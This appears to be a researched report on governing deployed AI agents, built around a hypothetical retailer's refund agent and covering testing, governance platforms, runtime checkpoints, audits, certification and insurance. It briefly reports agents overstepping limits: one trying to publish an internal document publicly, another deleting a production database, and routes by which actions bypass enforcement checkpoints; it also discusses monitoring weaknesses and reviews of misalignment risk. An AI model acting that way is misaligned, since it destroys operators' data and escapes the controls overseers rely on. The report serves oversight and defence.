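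An incident report should record which version was running, what the agent did, what its permissions allowed, who was affected, how long the fault lasted and how staff discovered it. Staff should also report near misses. Anthropic describes one of its own, in which an agent failed to upload a document to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and nothing leaked, but testers can now look for this type of failure. For each report, the retailer should add a new test case and name a person responsible for the fix.

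### Changes that need new tests

An agent can change after release even if no one at the retailer modifies it. IMDA recommends deciding beforehand which events trigger a review, including new models and tools, changes in the business or the law, and unexplained drops in performance. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refined prompts, a full governance review for model updates or greater autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

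| Change | What the retailer does again |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All sandbox tests, then the shadow stage and 10% of traffic |
| An engineer rewrites an instruction | All tests that code can grade, plus a sample for clerks to read |
| The agent gets a new tool or a higher payment limit | Risk tier, dangerous combinations and all sandbox tests, then a staged release of the new power |
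| The returns period changes from 30 to 60 days | Correction of the affected test cases, then all sandbox tests |
| Nothing known has changed, but errors rise | Investigation, then a fixed set of old tests to compare with earlier results |

If an organisation gives prompt changes a lighter review, it should hold fewer meetings but still run the same tests. Many models are highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and tests that code can grade take little effort to rerun. For example, a sentence added to make the agent sound more sympathetic could also make it more willing to grant exceptions.

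If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the retailer can't spend six months at 1% of traffic after each replacement. It can first run the new version in the shadow stage, which can process thousands of current requests within days. It can then split 10% of traffic at random between the old and new versions and compare them on the same mix of customers.

### Can live monitoring replace testing beforehand?

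Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release can't cover everything an agent might do, because developers design agents to choose their own steps. They add that most deployers can't afford thorough tests of long tasks, and conclude that people must assess agents' actions while the agents are running. IMDA takes a milder position, treating tests before release as a useful baseline that deployers need to supplement with monitoring.

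There is a strong argument for monitoring when staff can correct the agent's mistakes. Live requests include fraud, confusion and odd products that testers did not anticipate, and new cases keep appearing as customers change. The retailer would probably learn more from a month of careful checks at 10% of traffic than from another 5,000 sandbox runs on simple returns.

But monitoring works only if somebody notices the problem before the damage is permanent. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, so a reviewer reading the logs afterwards could not have prevented it. Requiring human approval before the deletion could have prevented it, but the experiments on approval suggest that people would often have approved it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves argue that current systems wear down the people who oversee them, which makes it risky to rely on them to prevent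 the most serious harms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

The retailer can set the balance separately for each action by comparing how quickly harm becomes permanent with how quickly staff would notice it. By the time a weekly audit finds a wrong refund, the 24-hour hold has expired, but the retailer can afford to lose $200. If the agent emails a customer's new address to a violent former partner, finding the message a minute later doesn't help. The retailer has to block such emails in software and test the block before the agent serves its first customer.

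## What AI governance platforms do

The retailer now has an authorisation profile, test results, approval rules, alerts and logs for its refund agent. A spreadsheet and a shared folder can hold all of this for one agent, but probably not for 40 agents that different departments have built or bought. Governance platforms are software that lists an organisation's AI systems, stores evidence about them and, in some cases, enforces rules on what they do.

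*PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance tools, reviewed ten prominent commercial platforms and found that they shared a set of functions, including a register of AI systems. Vendors typically keep how these platforms work internally confidential. Six functions matter most for agents.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and registering agents | Forms from staff, and scans of cloud accounts and computers | A list of agents and their owners |
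| Mapping agents to rules | Each agent's purpose, data and countries of use | The laws and company policies that apply |
| Collecting evidence | Test results, supplier documents and sign-offs | A file for auditors and managers |
| Routing approvals | A request to launch or change an agent, or to carry out one action | A decision with a name and a date |
| Checking actions | Each tool call, the agent's identity and the rules | Permission, refusal or a hold |
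| Keeping logs | Tool calls, decisions and replies from other systems | A record for investigators |

### Agents that nobody registered

Microsoft's Agent 365, launched in May 2026, includes a register of agents. According to Microsoft, the dashboard shows administrators how many agents the organisation has, which requests are waiting for approval and which agents have no owner.

Suppose a marketing employee at the retailer connects an agent to the voucher system with her own login. She doesn't fill in a form, so the agent never appears in the register. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that the other functions can't make up for this gap, because a platform can identify an agent, approve or refuse its requests and record its actions only if the agent contacts the platform. The reasoning is sound, although Oswal and Cadeddu have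 an interest in the conclusion because they both work for Aurite AI, a vendor building such a platform.

Scans find some unregistered agents. According to Petri's *Microsoft Agent 365 Adds New Tools to Discover and Govern AI Agents*, Microsoft's device-management software can detect the assistant OpenClaw on Windows computers that the company manages, and Microsoft plans to add Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. The scan would miss an agent on a private laptop. Detection alone doesn't bring an agent under control. A week after the launch, Heil (2026) noted in *Microsoft Agent 365* that an administrator still had to enrol each detected agent by hand, though Microsoft may have changed this since.

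Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several sources and investigating where they disagree. A live credential that matches no known agent is a bigger problem than code for an agent that nobody runs. The retailer could compare its payment provider's list of active credentials with the register every week. But that check would miss the voucher agent, because its actions appear in the logs as the employee's own.

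### Rules, evidence and approvals

IBM's watsonx.governance maps AI systems to policies, risks, controls and legal requirements, according to *AGL-1* (2026), a paper on the design of governance software. For the refund agent, the map might show the EU's duty to disclose that customers are dealing with an AI, and the company's $200 limit. The map depends on an accurate description of the agent. If the personnel department starts using the agent's software to rank job applicants and nobody updates the description, the map will omit the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

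Evidence collection fails when the platform counts documents without assessing them. A report on 50 runs of last year's model could fill the "tested before release" field as well as a report on 4,750 runs of the current one. The retailer can reduce this problem by recording the model version, the number of runs and the number of failures in separate fields, and by setting the entry to expire when the version changes.

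An approval record shows that someone clicked a button, but not that they looked at the photograph. Approvals can also be ineffective because the agent can act without them. If an engineer can issue the agent's payment credential before the compliance officer signs, the agent can start paying refunds while the request is still waiting. The platform should therefore release the credential only after the officer approves.

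### One $350 refund on two platforms

A customer asks for $350 back on a coat. The retailer requires a clerk to approve refunds above $200, but suppose for this comparison that the limit exists only in the governance platform. The agent reads "refund due" in a warehouse note, mistakes it for an approval and tries to pay immediately.

If the platform only keeps records, its register correctly shows the agent's owner, the $200 refund limit and the compliance officer's signature. But the agent sends its refund request straight to the payment provider, which accepts the agent's credential and pays. That night the platform imports the payment log, finds a refund over the limit and opens a case. The head of customer service reads the case the next morning, when the money may already have reached the customer.

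On a platform that can block requests, the request first goes to a gateway between the agent and the payment provider. The gateway identifies the agent from its login, compares $350 with the limit and withholds the payment. To send the request to a clerk, the platform needs more than a yes-or-no rule. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, describes rules that return a decision and further duties, such as obtaining human approval or writing an audit record. The clerk checks the photograph and releases or rejects the refund.

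The AWS product that checks tool requests outside the agent's own code is one such gateway. The example rule in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* allows refunds under $1,000. It would let the $350 refund through without a clerk, so the retailer would have to write its own limit.

The example rule also reads the amount from the agent's request, but the retailer's agent never supplies one, so the gateway would have no amount to check. The retailer could have ordinary code look up the price before the request reaches the gateway, or keep the limit in the payment system.

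The same AWS product can document requests or block them, depending on its settings. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a rule in this mode logs its result without affecting the request. The retailer could use it to count how many honest refunds a new rule would hold up. LOG_ONLY can also be applied to the whole set of rules, and this overrides their individual settings, so an administrator could see the $200 limit marked "ACTIVE" when the gateway wasn't enforcing it.

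### Every route must pass the checkpoint

To enforce a rule, a platform must decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect, and every route to that effect must pass through the platform's checkpoint. If either condition fails, the platform can only report what happened.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes one such checkpoint, but its guarantee does not cover any route that bypasses the checkpoint. *ZeroGate* (2026), another proposed design, lists routes that engineers can overlook, including retries, other credentials, direct calls to a service and background jobs. PocketOS's agent deleted the database through such a route.

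The retailer can close most of these routes by giving the payment credential only to the gateway. An agent that contacted the payment provider directly would then be unable to pay. Engineers should confirm this by trying to pay a refund without the gateway, because switching a setting from "log" to "enforce" doesn't block payments that bypass it.

Oswal and Cadeddu explain why two common alternatives are weaker. Checks inside the agent's program can fail when the program fails, and the same team can change both in one release. Network rules can let an agent reach the payment service but can't limit which payments it makes.

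One platform refuses any action that nobody has defined, then shows the attempt to an administrator, who can decide whether to allow such actions in future. It logs one row for each type of action rather than each attempt, because an agent may retry a refused request hundreds of times and fill the log. It stores the names of the request's fields but not their contents, since nobody has yet decided which contents are safe to keep.

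Enforcement requires more code and makes agents depend on the platform. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it. When the checkpoint is unavailable, no action should go through, so a fault in the platform stops every agent that depends on it. A platform that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for about 43 minutes a month. The retailer would have to delay about 50 refund requests, which is tolerable, but a hospital or a stock exchange might not accept the same interruption.

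### What the checkpoint can miss

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists what the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't do. The toolkit checks each action separately, so it can miss harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a customer database and then posting the customer list publicly.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) addresses this problem by basing the decision on the agent's identity, its previous actions, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. Each rule uses these to calculate the probability of a violation. The refund agent could then normally email customers, but not after opening internal fraud notes in the same run. A fixed permission cannot express that rule, because whether the agent may send an email depends on what it did earlier in the run. Two of the paper's authors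 work for Kyvvu, another vendor, and the paper lists risk calibration as an open problem.

A checkpoint can also be switched on and still do nothing. If nobody loads any rules into Microsoft's toolkit, it allows every action by default while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action without an explicit rule. In Oswal and Cadeddu's own product, a component meant to verify records checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready.

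Both faults went unnoticed because the software treated the absence of an error as proof that it was working. The retailer could instead send a $201 refund request for a dummy account through the gateway every morning and raise an alarm if the gateway doesn't hold it.

### Logs that don't answer the question

Microsoft's toolkit logs what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded, so the retailer would still have to compare the log with the payment provider's records.

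An investigator also needs to know who acted, with whose authority and under which version of the rules. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether agents' records can answer such questions, using 64 synthetic cases with some of the evidence removed or damaged. Treating the presence of a log as sufficient led to overstating what the records could show in 75% of the cases. Examining each question separately never led to overstatement, but its average accuracy was only 56%. Solozobov also designed that second method and set the correct answers by rule, so the results illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is in real companies.

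A log held only by the vendor is weak evidence in a dispute about the vendor's product. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, each entry contains a code calculated from earlier entries, so if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Customers can export the log and check it with separate software. Somebody with access to both the database and the signing key could still rewrite the log, but a customer with an earlier export could detect the change.

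### A young market

In February 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million that year and exceed $1 billion by 2030 (*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*). Doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year. Gartner attributes the demand partly to the spread of AI regulation.

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June, according to the vendor Truyo. The chart places vendors by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* names the 13 companies on it, including IBM, ServiceNow, SAP, OneTrust and Credo AI. AWS and Microsoft are not on the chart, although both sell ways to block agents' actions, so a buyer who used it as a shortlist would miss them.

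In November, IBM also announced its place in the first Magic Quadrant for "AI agent management platforms" (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026, *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*). The retailer could reasonably look for a product in either category.

Gartner also scores the products out of 5. The vendor Holistic AI reports that it received the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90, and one of the top three for governing agents, 3.81. It also quotes Gartner's warning that more than 100 vendors market AI governance but few products meet all the needs of large organisations. The scores are analysts' judgements, and Gartner describes its research as opinion, not fact, in a notice included in a press release from the vendor Trustible.

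### The claim that platforms make governance 3.4 times likelier to work

Gartner also reported in its February release that, in a survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025, those with governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance as those without. The release doesn't define effectiveness or give the percentages behind the ratio. Shares of 17% with a platform and 5% without would produce the same ratio as 85% and 25%, but in the first case most organisations with a platform would still fall short of high effectiveness.

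The survey found an association between buying a platform and governing effectively, which could arise even if the platforms had no effect. Firms with capable governance teams are probably more likely both to buy a platform and to govern well without one. In this invented example of 360 firms, 70% of those with strong teams and 10% of those with weak teams govern effectively, whether or not they buy a platform.

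| | Bought a platform | Didn't buy one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong teams | 56 of 80 effective | 14 of 20 effective |
| Weak teams | 4 of 40 effective | 22 of 220 effective |
| All firms | 60 of 120, or 50% | 36 of 240, or 15% |

In a survey, firms that bought AI governance platforms were 3.3 times more likely to govern AI effectively than firms that didn't. The platforms may have helped, but the ratio alone doesn't show that buying one made a difference to any firm.

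Two other Gartner releases describe a survey of the same size and dates, though Gartner doesn't say that it is the same one. In September, Gartner (2025) described the respondents as 360 leaders responsible for IT applications. Only 13% of them strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures for AI agents. If these leaders also supplied the 3.4 figure, they were judging the results of platforms they may have helped to choose.

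In November, Gartner (2025) reported that organisations which regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI, while those that invested in outside governance products were 1.9 times more likely. These figures are associations, and they measure business value rather than effective governance. Still, they give no reason to think that buying a product matters more than doing the assessments, which a company can do without one.

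### Has anyone tested the products independently?

No published independent test appears to measure how well commercial governance platforms find unregistered agents or block forbidden actions. The closest substitute is Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), in which an analyst firm compared 23 products in November. The comparison relied on public documents, so it shows how vendors describe their products but not how well the products work. The paper warns that a product may list AI systems across a whole company yet control only some of them.

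In Microsoft's test of its own toolkit, agents broke the rules in 26.67% of cases with only written safety instructions and in none with the toolkit, according to *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a blog post by the vendor PolicyLayer. The direction of this result is believable because code applies a rule every time. But 26.67% could mean four violations in 15 cases or 80 in 300. With 15 independent cases, zero violations would rule out only violation rates above about 18%.

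Academic tools have a similar weakness. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that each of four research systems for enforcing rules on agents came with its own benchmark. Oswal and Cadeddu had only a few private pilots and report no measured outcomes.

The retailer should therefore ask for a trial and try to make the platform fail.

| Test | Result that would count in the platform's favour |
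|---|---|
| Start an unregistered agent with a valid login | The platform reports it within a day |
| Send a $350 refund straight to the payment provider | The provider rejects it |
| Remove all the rules | Refunds stop and the dashboard shows a fault |
| Disconnect the platform for ten minutes | Refunds wait, then each goes through once |
| Delete one entry from an exported log | Separate software detects the gap |

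### Is a platform worth buying?

A platform becomes more useful as an organisation adds agents. If the retailer had 40 agents and suppliers changed each agent's model every three months, it would have to review 160 changes a year. A register could show which agents had missed a review and who was responsible for them. When a supplier reported a fault in a model, staff could find every agent that used it. An auditor or regulator could examine one set of records instead of asking each department for its own.

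The main danger is paper compliance. A complete register and a high compliance score can reassure managers even though no control has changed, and staff may fill in fields instead of testing agents. The vendor also has a reason to make customers' scores look good, because customers who see a problem may blame the product. The platform's score shouldn't replace the retailer's own tests or an independent audit.

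Customers can also become dependent on the vendor. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, a notice to customers, said that agents registered only through the old interface would stop working unless someone registered them again before 15 June 2026. Gartner expects vendors to merge and warns that the resulting products may no longer meet some users' needs. Microsoft's toolkit reduces this risk by storing rules and logs in standard formats, and the retailer should ask any vendor to do the same.

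The retailer doesn't need a platform for its single refund agent. Oswal and Cadeddu say that simpler checks are enough if an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works only within one organisation's systems and never has to prove its conduct to an outsider. The refund agent meets only the first condition, since it uses an outside payment provider and customers may dispute its decisions, but the provider's records would settle many of those disputes. If the retailer later buys a platform for 40 agents, it should still keep the $200 limit in the payment system, where it will still apply if the platform is set up wrongly or the vendor changes.

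## Independent audits, certification and insurance

So far the retailer has tested its refund agent, set the limits and kept the records itself. That may satisfy its managers, but a customer in a dispute, a large business client or an insurer has less reason to trust the retailer's own results. They may ask for independent assurance, which is still uncommon. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents.

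Sales pages use "tested", "audited", "certified" and "insured" almost interchangeably, but the words refer to different work.

| | What the outsider examines | Who usually pays | How long the result holds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one agent | Runs of a stated version with stated tools | The supplier or deployer | Until the model, instructions or tools change | Whether the company will test the next version |
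| Audit of an organisation's processes | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The organisation | It describes the period the auditor looked at | How often the agent refunds the wrong item |
| Certificate against a standard | Whether a company or product meets a list of written requirements | The company that wants the certificate | Often one to three years, with checks in between | Anything the standard doesn't require |
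| Insurer's assessment | How likely a claim is and what it would cost | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The policy term, usually a year | Harm that the policy excludes, or that never leads to a claim |

If the supplier replaces the model, an earlier test of the agent no longer applies. An audit of the supplier's release process is still useful because it gives the organisation deploying the agent some idea of whether the supplier will test the new model, although it can't show whether the new model will pass.

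### Singapore's testing programme

Singapore has tried to create a market for testing specific AI applications. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops AI testing tools, began pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testers. The pilot involved 17 deployers and 16 testers. That July, the organisers turned it into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to agents. Knovel's test for data leaks between departments at City Developments came out of this work.

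The pilot's main results were lessons about testing. Each application had its own risks, so the testers had to work out with the deployer what was worth measuring. Realistic test data was scarce, and the teams often had to create it. The pilot also confirmed that testers need to grade an application's intermediate steps and have people check language-model judges.

The programme doesn't certify anyone, and the pilot didn't rank the applications or set a pass mark. Companies volunteered, so those with the worst systems probably stayed away. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outsiders can test a company's own application within a few months, but it doesn't show how safe deployed applications are in general.

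### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, normally after one audit of the organisation's documents and another of what it does in practice. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

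ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so the refund agent's supplier could keep its certificate even if the agent got 5% of refunds wrong. Suppose the supplier's rules require it to test every new version on 500 refunds and have a director decide whether the result is acceptable. An auditor checks the records of the latest release and finds 500 runs, 25 wrong refunds and a signed note accepting the risk. The supplier has followed its process, but the same error rate at the retailer would mean about 2,250 wrong refunds among the 45,000 small refunds each month.

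An auditor might well object to such a generous director, but the objection would be to how the supplier assessed the risk. The auditor wouldn't run the agent to check whether the true figure was 5%.

The certificate can still help a buyer, because a supplier that keeps release records and follows up incidents is more likely to notice a fault and tell its customers about it. Tests of the current version cannot establish how likely the supplier is to do so.

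### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The best-known scheme for agents themselves is AIUC-1, from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents. AIUC-1 covers six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, reports that the scheme has over 50 safeguards, with third-party tests every quarter and a certificate that lasts a year.

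A company that wants the certificate first agrees with an auditor on which agent the audit will cover. According to the audit firm Sensiba, this stage includes reviewing the system's architecture and the evidence the company will have to produce. One main part of the audit then examines policies and operational controls, which BSI offers as a service in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The other is adversarial testing, in which testers simulate attacks on the agent. In *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the audit firm Schellman, the hosts describe thousands of these simulations.

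This is closer to what the retailer needs than ISO/IEC 42001, because it involves running the agent. A reference page, also titled *AIUC-1*, lists certificates for the customer-service agent Fin and the voice company ElevenLabs. It also quotes the software company UiPath, whose certification announcement mentions "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios".

However, the number of scenarios doesn't show how often certified agents fail, and no failure rates for them appear to be public. The strength of the evidence also varies between the standard's requirements. Some requirements in the safety and society domains involve judgement, and a company can meet them with documents alone.

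Quarterly tests are frequent compared with a three-year certificate, but suppliers also change models often. If a supplier replaces the model once a quarter, on a date unrelated to the tests, the version in use will be untested half the time on average. The retailer should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results and check that they list the model and tools it will use.

Who controls the standard also matters. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality site, points out that AIUC is a commercial initiative of one small company. The consortium includes buyers such as JP Morgan but also sellers of agents such as Salesforce and HubSpot. Consulting sellers makes sense because they know how agents fail, but they also gain from requirements that their products already meet. Buyers can't yet tell whether certified agents cause fewer incidents than others, because nobody has published a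 comparison.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most informative public examples of outside assurance come from reviews of a model developer. These reviews concern much larger dangers than wrong refunds, but the reviewers state what they saw and how it affected their judgement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low for its models. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Later claims concern how well the company would detect and contain harmful behaviour.

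Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change any of the conclusions.

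Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same overall conclusion but relied too much on the monitoring. That would matter when the next model arrived, because a risk kept low by limited capabilities may rise as they grow.

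METR's access has varied between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft, written answers and interviews with staff. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version of another report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests,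 and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported the conclusion.

Evaluators gained much deeper access that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

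Readers could check much less of this deeper work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

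The retailer has a similar reason to ask a supplier for examples of attacks that the supplier's monitoring missed, because a few examples may change the retailer's opinion more than a summary would.

### Levels of assurance

An audit by an outside reviewer can mean reading a company's report or spending months working inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. The proposal is for developers of the most advanced models.

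At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 gives them more unpublished information and a wider view of the company, so they depend less on its statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

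By this description, METR's October review was probably near the bottom of the scale, since it relied on a report Anthropic wrote. Employee-like access looks like a move towards AAL-2.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. A thorough AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's controls are poor. If companies start to advertise their level, buyers may mistake it for a safety grade.

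Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, checking fast-changing ones automatically, and conducting a new review after a major release or serious incident. This would prevent annual certificates from staying in force after they are out of date, provided the auditor hears about the changes.

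A retailer could use the same idea when it hires an auditor for the refund agent. For a small fee, the auditor might read the retailer's test report and comment on it. For a larger fee, the auditor could choose 500 new requests, run them without the retailer's engineers present, and compare the results with the payment provider's records. The second audit would be harder to manipulate and more likely to find the retailer's honest mistakes.

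### When the client pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for being strict may lose business to a more lenient one. Even if every auditor is honest, a company can benefit from shopping around. If five auditors each independently have a 20% chance of passing a borderline agent, a company that hires all five has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can then publish only that result.

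To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A public register of every audit a company begins would also help, because readers could see when a report was missing.

Consultancies have a further conflict if they sell the technology they assess. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic works with, has also had a business group since December 2025 that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on this work, but its staff who sell Anthropic's models still have a reason to dislike a damaging report. Separate teams and separate pay would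 reduce the problem, and a buyer can ask whether the consultancy has them.

A milder form of the conflict arises when an auditor helps a client prepare. Sensiba describes auditors who help companies gather evidence and identify gaps during AIUC-1 certification. Identifying gaps is part of any audit, but an auditor that designs the missing control would later be judging its own work. International rules forbid bodies that certify management systems from advising clients on the systems they certify, and the same rule would make sense for certifiers of agents.

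Independence can also be in doubt when no large fee is involved. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has close ties to Anthropic, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Some of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where living with or dating someone at the client would normally count as a conflict of interest.

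METR's record partly answers the objections. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, found a counting error and suggested that the company had passed its own warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have been gentler. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in its reviews of October 2025 and of May, October and November 2026. Anthropic may have been right each time, but we can't tell from these reviews what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous. The objection that the company can withdraw access therefore seems the most serious. More courtesy or more skilled evaluators won't fix that, but a law, or a contract that the company can't easily end, might.

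### Too few auditors, and findings nobody can read

People who can test an agent, read its logs and understand a client's business are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. In the EconoTimes report, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

The British government has tried to build an AI assurance industry. In 2024 it estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, employing 12,572 people and adding about £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan for third-party assurance, which listed uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles. The department promised an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to draft a code of ethics and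 a skills framework, as steps towards a recognised profession.

These figures measure the size of the industry, but not how many agents the firms have examined or how many faults they found. The government's caution about certifying auditors immediately is reasonable, because an accreditation body must first know what a competent audit involves, and methods for auditing agents are still changing every few months.

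Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme to accredit auditors, with a body to oversee them modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would risk more than losing their next client. However, financial scandals have continued under this kind of supervision.

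Making auditors liable for careless work would have a similar effect, but it could also lead them to write very narrow opinions or refuse to examine new kinds of agent. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for good-faith audits if the auditors follow established practice, though little practice is established yet for auditing agents.

Evaluators can publish more of their findings without waiting for any of this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own view and see which evaluators did a good job. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right aim for the danger of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that danger are too vague to verify, and argues that outside investigators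 should mostly produce new evidence.

A refund agent is different because the claim "no more than one unauthorised refund in 4,750 requests" is precise enough to verify. But the argument for publishing evidence applies at least as strongly. A supplier could release a two-page summary of the auditor's findings without revealing customers' data or the wording of successful attacks. If an auditor's summaries never mentioned a failure, readers would soon have reason to question how thorough its audits were.

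### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance adds a party that loses money if an assessment is wrong. It is hard for the retailer to know whether it already has cover for its agent, because many liability policies don't mention AI. An existing policy for professional errors or cyber incidents might still cover an agent's mistake. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and policyholders often find out whether they have it only through a dispute.

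Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professional firms. Insurers can choose whether to apply these exclusions, so two retailers with the same agent could have quite different cover. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, because companies can't plan while the decisions are pending. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which would gain customers if ordinary policies excluded AI.

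Specialist policies are filling part of the gap. Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has offered cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected from an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. But it might not cover mistakes that an agent makes at the expected rate. To claim in the bereavement fare case, Air Canada would have needed to show that its chatbot's performance had deteriorated, which one wrong answer wouldn't have proved.

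A company has to pass AIUC's certification audit before it can get insurance, and AIUC says the price depends on the result. The podcast with Dattani presents this as a change in incentives, because a tester loses money by being too lenient if it also insures the agent. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on who bears the loss. If AIUC earns fees while other insurers at Lloyd's pay most of the claims, a lenient test costs AIUC less.

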